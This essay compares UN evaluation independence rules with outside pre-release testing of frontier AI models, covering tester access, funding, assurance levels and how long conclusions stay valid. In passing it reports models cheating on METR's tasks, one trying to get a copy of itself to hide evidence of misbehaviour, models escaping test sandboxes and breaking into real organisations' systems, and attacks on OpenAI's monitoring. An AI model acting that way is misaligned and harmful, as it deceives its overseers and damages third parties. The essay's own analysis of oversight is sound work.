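In their 2014 study for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas scored central evaluation functions on 66 indicators. They judged nine organisations to be high performers, six average and nine below average. Independence was the best developed of the five qualities they assessed. They rated two organisations high on independence, 16 above average, six average and six well below an acceptable level. These counts total 30, but the study covered only 28 organisations, so the exact split is uncertain.

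Organisations with a stand-alone evaluation office scored better than those that combined evaluation with audit or planning. Larger organisations also scored better, and they can more easily afford a separate office, so separation may not be why they scored better. The inspectors had a low opinion of the evaluation reports and found little solid information about their quality.

By then, UNEG's peer reviews, which began in 2006, had covered only nine organisations. UNEG first reviewed the World Intellectual Property Organization's evaluation function between October 2024 and January 2025, at that organisation's request. Three of the four panel members were senior staff from other UN evaluation offices. Such reviewers know the work well, but they are judging a colleague in their network who may one day review them. GTZ's project managers had a similar arrangement.

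An outside team reviewed UNDP's evaluation policy in late 2024, and UNDP (2024) presented the results to its Executive Board. The team found the central office robust and independent, mainly because it reports directly to the Board. Interviewees described decentralized evaluations as less rigorous and more open to interference from management, which is consistent with the sentence counts from Eckhard and colleagues. UNDP had also missed its 1 percent funding target. Between 2018 and 2023 it spent less than planned on decentralized evaluations, even by its own units' figures.

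The Board had asked the Independent Evaluation Office to organise this review of the policy the office works under, which is a smaller version of the problem the policy is meant to prevent. Still, the review team did not simply give the office what it wanted. The team recommended a single term of at least six years for the director. The office replied that UNDP should also consider other options, such as two five-year terms, which would match UNDP's other oversight offices, but the 2025 policy kept to a single term.

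UNDP ties the office's budget to the previous year's programme spending, so the director no longer has to negotiate with senior management every year. But the budget falls whenever the programmes shrink, so the team recommended a minimum.

The risk is real because UN organisations have been losing funding. MOPAN, a network of donor states that assesses multilateral organisations, found in a survey that ten of them had reduced resources for monitoring, evaluation and data work. This does not show that evaluation lost more than other functions, but MOPAN warns that such reductions make it harder for member states to track results just when they most need the evidence. It advises organisations to protect evaluation from across-the-board cuts.

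### What does distance cost?

Some people in the field think agencies have taken independence too far. 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation, considers the argument for independence overstated. In *Civil society organisations and donors*, Fabra-Mata asks whether the search for independence does more harm than good. He notes that donors and charities tend to equate independence with hiring outside consultants.

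A post from the American Evaluation Association (2025) describes two common worries. The first is that if evaluators cannot move on to other jobs in the organisation, good people may see evaluation as a dead end and stay away. UNDP bans rehiring its evaluation director, so anyone who wants a long career there will hesitate to apply. The second is that staff who expect evaluators to hold them to account will cooperate less and resist the lessons.

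Picciotto accepts part of this. He writes that external evaluators often understand too little about the setting they work in, and he quotes the evaluator Jane Davidson on what staff may ask a stranger: "why would we share insights with you?" He responds by distinguishing independence from isolation. Independent evaluators are free from the managers' control but still talk to them. If evaluators cut themselves off, or set out to name and shame, they lose informal knowledge that isn't in the files.

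Picciotto therefore prefers an internal office that the governing body funds and controls. Its staff are close enough to the work to learn how it is done, but managers cannot give them orders. He also wants managers to keep evaluating their own projects, because they can do it faster and more cheaply. The independent office then checks a selection of those evaluations and asks the larger questions that managers are unlikely to raise. He compares this to a company that keeps its own accounts and has an auditor check them.

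World Bank managers have a right to comment on a draft evaluation, but the evaluators decide whether to change it. Boehmer and colleagues, who worked in the Bank's evaluation office, cite a 2004 external review which found that contact with management did not undermine independence and recommended more of it. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) says that evaluators should be open to criticism of their reports but must refuse to distort the findings. It can be hard to tell legitimate criticism from pressure to distort, especially when the manager is sincere. It helps if the evaluator has the final say and the manager can publish a reply.

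The evidence on whether organisations use evaluations gives the objection limited support. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas found that use was consistently low, and no better than average even where the evaluation function performed well. But they linked this to an emphasis on accountability at the expense of learning, and most of the offices they studied involved stakeholders well while protecting their independence. The people who run programmes commission the decentralized evaluations, so these should have more influence if distance is the main obstacle. At UNDP they seem to have less. The 2024 review found that central evaluations shaped important decisions about programmes and money, while managers often made little use of the decentralized ones.

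Independence does not guarantee accountability either. As the American Evaluation Association's post points out, the people who receive the reports need enough knowledge, information and motivation to hold managers to account. An evaluation office can do little if the board ignores its reports.

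## Is a test before release an evaluation in the UN sense?

Strictly speaking, a pre-release test is not an evaluation in the UN sense. UN evaluators mostly study work after it has produced results or failed to, whereas a pre-release test helps a developer decide whether to launch a model. UN agencies have another name for judgements made before a decision, and their rules give the people making them much less protection than evaluators get.

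### Where UNEG draws the lines

UNEG defines evaluation partly by its subject, which is how far an undertaking achieved its expected results and what else it caused. In an annex to the norms, it separates evaluation from eight other activities, though it accepts that they may overlap. Two of these are research and internal consulting. The other six all have some counterpart in AI:

| Activity | What it involves |
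|---|---|
| Appraisal | Judging the potential value of an undertaking before anyone decides to go ahead |
| Monitoring | Management's own continuous check on progress against the plan |
| Review | A periodic or one-off look at performance, often quick, without the full process of an evaluation |
| Inspection | A general search for weak points and faults, with proposals for fixing them |
| Investigation | Examining a specific claim of wrongdoing and collecting evidence for possible discipline or prosecution |
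| Audit | Checking management's controls, including its handling of risk and the reliability of its information |

A capability test before launch is closest to appraisal because, although the model already exists, the developer still has to decide whether to release it and no customer has used it yet. Parts of the test resemble inspection, especially when testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses the developer can fix.

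Others use "evaluation" more loosely. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) treats "ex-ante evaluation" as a type of evaluation and lists it as a term related to appraisal. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to any activity that measures or analyses an AI model or the organisation running it. AI testers can therefore call their work evaluation, but they cannot assume that UNEG's rules apply to it.

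Outsiders also review developers' safety reports. This is closer to an audit than to what UNEG calls a review, because the reviewer checks whether the developer's evidence supports the report's conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says reviewers look for unstated assumptions, selective use of data and circular arguments. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first true audits in frontier AI, and place it at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Such a review also contributes to an appraisal if the developer commissions it before deciding on a release.

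A periodic assessment of a whole company, which METR has begun to attempt, comes closest to a UN evaluation, though much of the work would still be auditing. UNEG's definition covers "institutional performance", and an assessor could examine the company's past incidents and release decisions, and whether it kept its promises.

### How the UN judges before a decision

UNDP requires an appraisal of almost every development project, and the procedure in its *Appraise and Approve* involves little independence. The head of the country office appoints a committee of at least four people, chaired by a UNDP staff member. Members can include officials from the organisation that will carry out the project, and outside experts may join if invited. The committee receives the papers at least a week before it meets, then recommends approval, approval with changes or rejection. The head of the office, or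 a colleague with delegated authority, makes the final decision and can depart from the recommendation if the file records the difference.

The rules are stricter on social and environmental standards, where an inadequate score is supposed to stop a project. This seems to conflict with another paragraph, which lets managers approve a project with an inadequate overall rating if they think the benefits outweigh the problems and first write a plan for managing the risks.

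For whole country programmes, the regional bureau convenes the committee. One of the committee's inputs is what UNDP calls an "independent review", but this would not satisfy Norm 4 because the reviewers belong to UNDP's policy and programme bureau, which is part of management.

A developer that invites METR arguably gets a more independent appraisal than UNDP does, but UNDP does not rely on appraisal alone. The Executive Board has to approve each country programme, the government has to agree to the projects, and the Independent Evaluation Office studies every programme at least once every two cycles. If an appraisal was too optimistic, an independent evaluator has a reasonable chance of noticing later.

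Testing before release plays a much larger role in AI than in the UN. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report flaws in AI systems, finds that policy discussions often centre on pre-release testing by the developer's own staff or by contractors. It describes evaluation after release as an essential complement. Applying Norm 4 to a pre-release test extends a rule written mainly for looking back to a judgement that the UN leaves largely to management. There may be good reasons to do so, but they would have to come from outside UN practice.

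### What changes when the judgement comes first

The evaluators in Albania could count the people who received social services. Someone testing a model before release has no such results and must infer from indirect measures what people might do with it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may show only that a model knows general microbiology and provide little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon. Failing to find a danger is also weak evidence that there isn't one. The Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying to find them.

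Testers have an advantage over UN evaluators because they can run the same model with and without a safeguard and compare the results. Nobody could rerun Albania's reforms without UNDP to see what difference it made.

UN evaluators also have more control over timing than pre-release testers do. They have deadlines, because UNEG wants findings to arrive in time for the decisions they are meant to inform. The Albania evaluation came out three months before the next programme began. But two programme cycles last about ten years, and the evaluation office decides when in that period to do its work. A pre-release test has to fit between a finished model and its launch, and the developer controls both dates. Brundage and colleagues expect even a limited audit of one system to take a few weeks to a few months. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths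 most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the choice to the developer.

UNEG also tells evaluators to check at the start that they have a clear subject, enough data at a reasonable cost and no major obstacle to impartiality. If any of these conditions isn't met, they can change the scope or the timing. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating spoiled METR's measurement. A UN evaluator with a similar problem could postpone the study, but a tester who postpones usually won't finish before the launch.

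A bad result also does more harm to the organisation being assessed if it comes before a decision. By the time UN evaluators report, the agency has usually spent most of the money, so the main damage is to its reputation and perhaps its next budget. An unfavourable test before release can delay a product and its revenue while competitors release theirs. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model too early so that it launches on schedule. Outside testers do not answer to the same managers, but they may also feel pressure if they want to be invited back.

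Finally, a model may change after the test, unlike a finished aid project. Its behaviour depends partly on the developer's standing instructions, the filters around it and the tools it can use, and the developer can alter any of these. The version that testers receive may already differ from the one that customers get. The British institute, for example, could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

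Some harm can also occur before a pre-release test begins. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a model just before release is therefore too late for risks from the developer's internal use of it. Evaluators later investigated the agents involved, which is close to what UNEG calls an investigation, although they examined the behaviour of models rather than staff misconduct.

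### Does independence matter less before a decision?

One argument is that independence matters less because the test only informs the developer, who makes the release decision and is responsible for it. A developer that wants to avoid an expensive accident has good reason to want bad news, and any competent tester can provide it. The Frontier Model Forum describes some outside experts as extra capacity for the developer's own team, brought in to design specialised tests rather than to judge the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Finding such problems takes skill and access, and too much distance from the developer might make this harder.

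This argument would also exempt UN evaluations from independence, because they too only inform decisions. UNEG states that evaluation is not in itself a decision-making process, but still requires it to be independent. A biased report can lead to a bad decision even if the evaluator has no vote. Companies also cite test results in system cards, where customers and governments may take them as reassurance.

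The opposing argument is that independence matters more before a decision because the pressure is greatest then. The German aid figures give this some support, because the reviewers chosen by GTZ's project managers were very generous to projects that a bad review could still have ended. But the figures don't show how much of this generosity came from the timing and how much from letting managers choose their reviewers. Both factors are often present in a pre-release test, since the decision is still open and the developer has chosen the tester.

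The pressure also depends on how much the finding determines the decision. UNDP's appraisal committee has to recommend one of three outcomes. AI testers have no agreed equivalent, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how anyone should disclose or act on the results of external assessments. A developer has less reason to pressure a tester whose findings it can easily disregard, but such a test is also less useful.

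How much independence a test needs probably depends on who relies on it. If a developer hires a biologist to improve its internal tests, competence may be enough. If the developer cites an outside result as evidence that a model is safe to release, readers need some assurance that the tester was free to say otherwise. They need that assurance more than readers of a UNDP appraisal do, because they cannot count on an independent evaluation later.

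### When should a conclusion expire?

UNDP's 2015 evaluation of Albania may be out of date as advice, but it still records what UNDP had done by then. A pre-release finding is partly a forecast about a product, so it can become wrong when the product changes. UNDP says that one kind of early permission, in which managers let a partner start spending before everyone has signed the project document, lapses after 90 days.

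Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits of frontier AI. Each conclusion would specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and the changes that would require a new assessment. The conclusion would lapse after a material change or at the end of a fixed period. Developers would warn auditors of changes in advance, and the certification would be flagged or downgraded until the auditors had done a reassessment. Under a comparable rule in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if its changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

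They also want things that change faster to be assessed more often. Auditors might examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after training runs, releases and serious incidents. The behaviour of a live product would need continuous automated monitoring. Such monitoring would be far from UN practice, since UNEG treats monitoring as management's job and UNDP wants a clear line between monitoring and evaluation. An outsider who watches a system all the time may notice changes sooner, but could also become part of how the company runs it.

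The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a material change, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. Giving a model one new tool, or slightly relaxing a filter, can look minor and still make misuse much easier. A loose rule would leave old conclusions in place after the system had changed, while a strict one could require testers to repeat their work constantly. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000. Three full audits a year would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, although repeats should be cheaper. A large developer could afford that, but staff may be harder to find because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, only a handful of organisations can do rigorous external evaluations.

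An expiry rule also works only if someone notices the change. Under the second level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would verify that the model on sale is the one they examined, which requires access after launch. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk. Until that changes, a fixed end date may be the more practical safeguard, because readers can check it without the developer's help.

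## Who decides what a tester can see, and for how long?

Norm 4 links an evaluation office's independence to free access to information. UNDP's Administrator has to secure that access, so evaluators do not need an invitation from the people they evaluate. A country office can be slow to hand over its files, but it cannot pick a different evaluation office for the next country study. An AI developer, by contrast, usually decides which outsiders test each model before release, which version they receive, what else they may read and when their access ends.

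### An exchange without payment

The developer gives the tester access to an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards removed or its reasoning visible. The tester provides tasks, staff who know how to run them, and a name that readers trust more than the developer's own. The developer may learn of a problem while it can still fix it, and can later cite the result in its system card. The tester gets something to publish and a chance to try its methods on the strongest models. This last benefit matters a lot to METR, which called the science of evaluations its top priority in a statement about its role, and wrote that any growth in its third-party testing would depend partly on whether companies gave it the necessary access.

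When the developer trains another model, both sides would like another round of testing. The next round can follow soon after the last. METR, for example, published summaries of its tests on four Anthropic models between 9 June and 9 November 2026.

Suppose a tester finds something embarrassing shortly before a launch. It can publish the finding in full or soften it. Let B be the extra good that full publication does now, V the value of testing one later model, and n the number of later models at stake. The tester thinks the developer will invite it back with probability p after a soft report and q after a harsh one. Softening then looks better when

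(p − q) × n × V > B

In an invented example, B = 5, V = 10, p = 90% and q = 60%. If only one later model is at stake, the tester loses 3 on average by publishing a harsh report, which is less than 5, so it publishes. If a lost invitation would shut it out of the next four models, the expected loss is 12, so it softens the report.

The tester may feel this pressure without any threat from the developer, because p and q are only the tester's guesses. Even a conscientious tester may have a reason to soften its findings, since V could consist entirely of dangers it hopes to catch in later models. This resembles Michaelowa and Borrmann's model of aid consultants, with access in place of the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's pay not to depend on its findings, but warn that the auditor may still think "continued access" depends on them.

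The formula leaves out reputation, which has the opposite effect. If readers catch a tester softening its reports, its name becomes less valuable to everyone, including the developer that wanted to use it for credibility. A developer that drops a critical tester may also seem to be hiding something, and it will find few replacements for a tester like METR.

METR's dealings with OpenAI suggest that ordinary criticism does not end the relationship. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June 2026. That October, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system and reported new weaknesses in it. But neither result blocked a launch. The published record contains little evidence of how a developer would treat a tester whose finding ought to stop a release, and it cannot show what testers decided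 to leave out.

### METR's access from 2023 to 2026

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement for its first published tests, on GPT-4 and an early Claude in March 2023. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the release. METR later clarified that the tests were not audits because people had misunderstood its role.

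METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had provided several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. METR could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) either. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that reliably judging the risky abilities METR was looking for would require both the final version and fine-tuning by the testers.

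METR's report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came out on 16 April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds. METR expected that more effort to draw out the models' abilities would produce higher scores. Its result was therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what o3 could do, which makes it less useful for judging whether the model is too dangerous to release.

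For GPT-5 that summer, METR could also examine the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of this reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading, though this added confidence depended on OpenAI's word.

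METR had much deeper access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw reasoning. It also supplied a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness, updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and reports of internal incidents. In some of these incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR does not state how long it had access to the model.

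Sol's cheating still prevented a robust measurement. But METR took comfort that OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and shared it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. That reassurance may not extend to later models. A model that seems better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection, and METR considers this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm". Checking it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

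METR began to run out of difficult tasks when testing Anthropic's models. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

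METR needed harder tasks ready to run, so better access would not have solved that problem. In November, a METR team reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models, which METR can test without an invitation (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Ten business days

METR's more recent summaries are more precise about how long access lasted. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days. Its own tests only supplemented information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member.

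METR (2026) also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic complied with the risk thresholds in its own policies, or assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it tends to do what its developer intends.

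The newest of these tests was of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) published the summary on 9 November, nearly seven weeks after the observations in it, which date from 23 September. METR had API access and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. It based this mainly on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Another METR report calls the tested version "Model 3 Early", so customers may have received a somewhat different one.

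As METR's tasks become less informative, it has to rely more on what the developer tells it, so it needs a different kind of access. Another ten days with a model would let METR run more tasks and perhaps repeat some of Anthropic's benchmarks, but would barely help it check an employee's statement about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. To check that, METR would need internal records and more people to interview. It got much more internal information for a separate assessment of Anthropic, published four days before the Mythos 5.2 summary.

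### What can an auditor detect with each level of access?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit. An auditor at a higher level sees more and takes less on trust:

| Level | What auditors can see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Several versions of a model through an API, with its reasoning and with safety filters on or off; a little internal information; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any intentional concealment |
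| 2 (moderate) | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from stated policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Every model in full; training data; internal communications about safety; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
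| 4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records from all the company's computing; premises and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, auditors accept most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they spend months gathering direct evidence and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 2 might cost $1 million or more, and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. If large investments began soon, they thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

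METR's pre-release tests look like level 1. Its access to Sol was typical of that level. It had API access to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for ten business days, which is short even for level 1, though the whole engagement may have lasted longer. Such tests can catch a danger that the developer has overlooked, but they are poor evidence that the developer isn't hiding one, because level 1 cannot detect intentional concealment.

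Brundage and colleagues give an example of a level 1 conclusion that begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access". Stating these limits is good practice, because a reader who sees only "no evidence of danger" can't tell how long the testers looked.

Who decides what the auditor sees also depends on the level. At level 1, the auditor works mostly with what the company provides. By level 3, it has the authority to examine any system, process or decision, and at level 4, several audit teams can inspect the premises at short notice. On paper, the "unfettered access" that UNDP promises its evaluation office is closest to level 3. UNDP does not use cryptographic records, presumably because construction projects are harder to hide than training runs.

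### Why developers limit access

Developers want to protect their trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that some of what an auditor might want is commercially valuable, including training data and a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which someone could use to copy the model. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict who can see certain information. Developers also worry that a tester they share with competitors could accidentally carry knowledge from one company to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all given METR access, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

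Anthropic said the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR has some sympathy with the general point and thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence.

The argument is strong for weights and training methods but weaker for records of who approved a release or how the company handled an incident, since a competitor would usually learn little from them. But such records can be embarrassing, and as long as the developer alone decides what is secret and what is only embarrassing, outsiders cannot check that it has decided fairly.

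Access also creates a security risk, because every organisation that has it is another target for attackers. METR had two incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access only to public models and ran up a substantial bill. Losing a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious. In May, METR noticed attackers systematically probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

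Testing can also cause harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside evaluation partner, had left the connection open. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data, and took full responsibility.

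In response, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only barrier, and concluded that such tests need several. By 1 September it had added safeguards and let the outside tests resume, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic详解7·30安全事件* (2026). The suspension was reasonable and short, but it shows that a tester can suddenly lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings, which could be a serious problem if a launch is only weeks away.

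These incidents are a good reason to isolate dangerous tests but a poor reason to exclude outside testers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own internal testing, so a developer that tests alone can cause the same kind of harm. The incidents also have no bearing on whether a tester should read documents or interview staff, since neither involves running a model.

### Secure environments

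Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine sensitive material in secure environments, where they can run tests but cannot take the material away. Companies already do something similar before a merger, when a "clean team" studies the other company's confidential information in a "clean room" and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could work on the developer's premises or on a monitored laptop, or several auditors could each see only part of the material. Anthropic has moved in this direction by giving six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

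The test should also be protected from the developer. If a developer can watch a test, it can learn the questions and train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the test. This conflicts with the lesson of the July incidents, which is that someone has to monitor a dangerous test. After those incidents, Anthropic installed software to detect models trying to escape from a test environment and stop them before they act. If the developer does the monitoring, it may see the questions.

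A secure enclave could resolve part of this conflict. It is a protected area of a chip where a program can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models not in commercial use. For now, a tester that needs a frontier model will probably have to let the developer see some of its work or take on more of the security burden itself.

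### Fixed terms and adverse inference

A secure testing environment does not ensure that a company will invite a tester back. Brundage and colleagues propose agreements that specify what auditors may examine, how they may use it, and when the company may restrict or revoke their access. An independent mediator would settle disputes quickly, so that a company could not win one by stalling until launch. The AI Evaluator Forum has recommended baseline standards for such agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts from those it uses.

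In the simple model, the aim is to make p equal to q, so that a harsh report no longer affects the tester's chance of returning. An agreement covering a single release cannot do this, because the developer can decline to sign another. The agreement would have to cover several releases or several years, and let the developer end it early only for a reason such as a security breach. UNDP's evaluation director has similar protection in a seven-year term. Even with a longer agreement, the pressure could return near its end unless someone other than the developer chose the next tester.

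Fixed terms can also be unsuited to the work. A guarantee of ten business days is of little use if the work needs thirty, and a list of documents written this year may omit documents that matter next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope of their work when they find something unexpected. An agreement could guarantee a minimum and let the tester ask for more, but this again raises the question of what happens when the developer refuses.

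One proposed answer is adverse inference, which means treating an unjustified refusal of access as a bad sign. Its proponents cite two financial auditing standards as precedents, but those are milder. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, without assuming that the books are wrong. The milder approach may be a better starting point for AI. A tester can truthfully report that it could not reach a conclusion about a model's safeguards because the developer withheld the final version, without guessing at the developer's motives.

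Adverse inference should discourage refusals, because a developer could no longer count on a clean report after withholding the worst evidence. But it works only if the tester knows the evidence exists, so it would miss a secret training run. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking a company's computing use, sampling its logs at random and protecting employees who report concealment. Deciding whether a refusal is justified is also difficult, because an arbitrator would often have to see the withheld information to judge. A developer that never invites a tester avoids adverse inference altogether, unless customers or governments treat the absence of a report as a warning.

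An easier step, which would not require new institutions, is for testers to state in every report which version they tested, how many days they had it, and what they asked for and did not get. METR already reports much of this, including the number of days in its September summaries. The refused requests would be the most useful part for readers, but testers would be most nervous about publishing them if they hoped to test the developer's next model.

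## What do testers receive from the developers they test?

A developer can give a tester access to an unreleased model, money, free use of its other models and perhaps a job later. UN evaluators are also paid by the organisation they evaluate. UNDP pays the staff of its Independent Evaluation Office and the consultants the office hires, so a strict ban on such payments would disqualify them all.

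### Who can stop the payments?

The evaluators who criticised UNDP's work in Albania did not depend on the Albanian country office for their pay. The Executive Board approves the evaluation office's budget, and that office's director decides how to spend it. To punish the evaluators financially, managers in Albania would have had to persuade the board's member states to cut the whole office's budget over one country report.

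A developer that pays for tests can stop ordering them without giving a reason or getting anyone's agreement, though it may still owe the fee for the current test whatever the result. A small tester with salaries to pay is in much the same position as a consultant who needs a country office's next contract.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, through direct payment, subsidised use of its models or both, though some decline it. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results, which rules out the most obvious kind of pressure. But Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

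### Donations or fees?

METR takes no money from AI companies. It names another tester, the British AI Security Institute, among its funders, along with the Audacious Project, several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

METR used to allow donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" cover money that an employee asks a charitable fund to send. The rule does not mention former employees, who may still own shares.

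Donors can also have preferences about the findings. A METR donor is probably worried about advanced AI and may welcome evidence that the worry is justified. This would push a tester towards harshness, which is also bias under Norm 5. Having many donors helps, since METR then depends less on each one.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the opposite approach. Apollo thinks evaluators should earn a fair wage, as they do in established industries, and generally asks its clients for market rates. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

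Apollo began with philanthropic support, including start-up funding listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and none of the investors Apollo names is a frontier developer.

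The new company also sells a product. Apollo is building tools that monitor AI coding agents, initially for companies at the forefront of developing or using them. A developer could therefore buy Apollo's tools while Apollo tests its models. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed.

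Apollo has put its product work in a separate arm and reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders. That director may put the mission above other considerations, but the other two directors could presumably outvote them. Apollo plans to add a second independent seat if the board grows to six.

A commercial tester can still refuse to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo Research said publicly that it had declined to provide a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This is only one case, but a tester that cared mainly about pleasing its clients would probably have written a reassuring assessment.

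METR's approach gives developers less financial influence, but some testers may be unable to copy it. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the amount of testing that governments and the public now want. Taxpayers can also fund testing. Brundage and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £66 million a year, enough for more than 100 technical staff, and no developer can withhold it.

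### Free use of models

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a unit of text such as a word or part of one. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. METR does not consider this accepting funding, but OpenAI lists credits for using its models as a form of compensation.

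Free tokens can be a form of access or work like a donation, depending on how METR uses them. If METR is testing an unreleased model, they are access, since nobody can buy that model yet. But if its engineers use a released model to write software, the tokens work like a donation, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them.

UNDP's evaluation office also relies on the agency's support services, but a country office cannot cut off those services, whereas a developer can withdraw free tokens at any time. METR could reduce its dependence on developers by paying for the tokens it uses in ordinary research. It could at least publish their yearly value at list prices, so that readers could judge how much METR would lose if developers withdrew them.

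### The FrontierMath dispute

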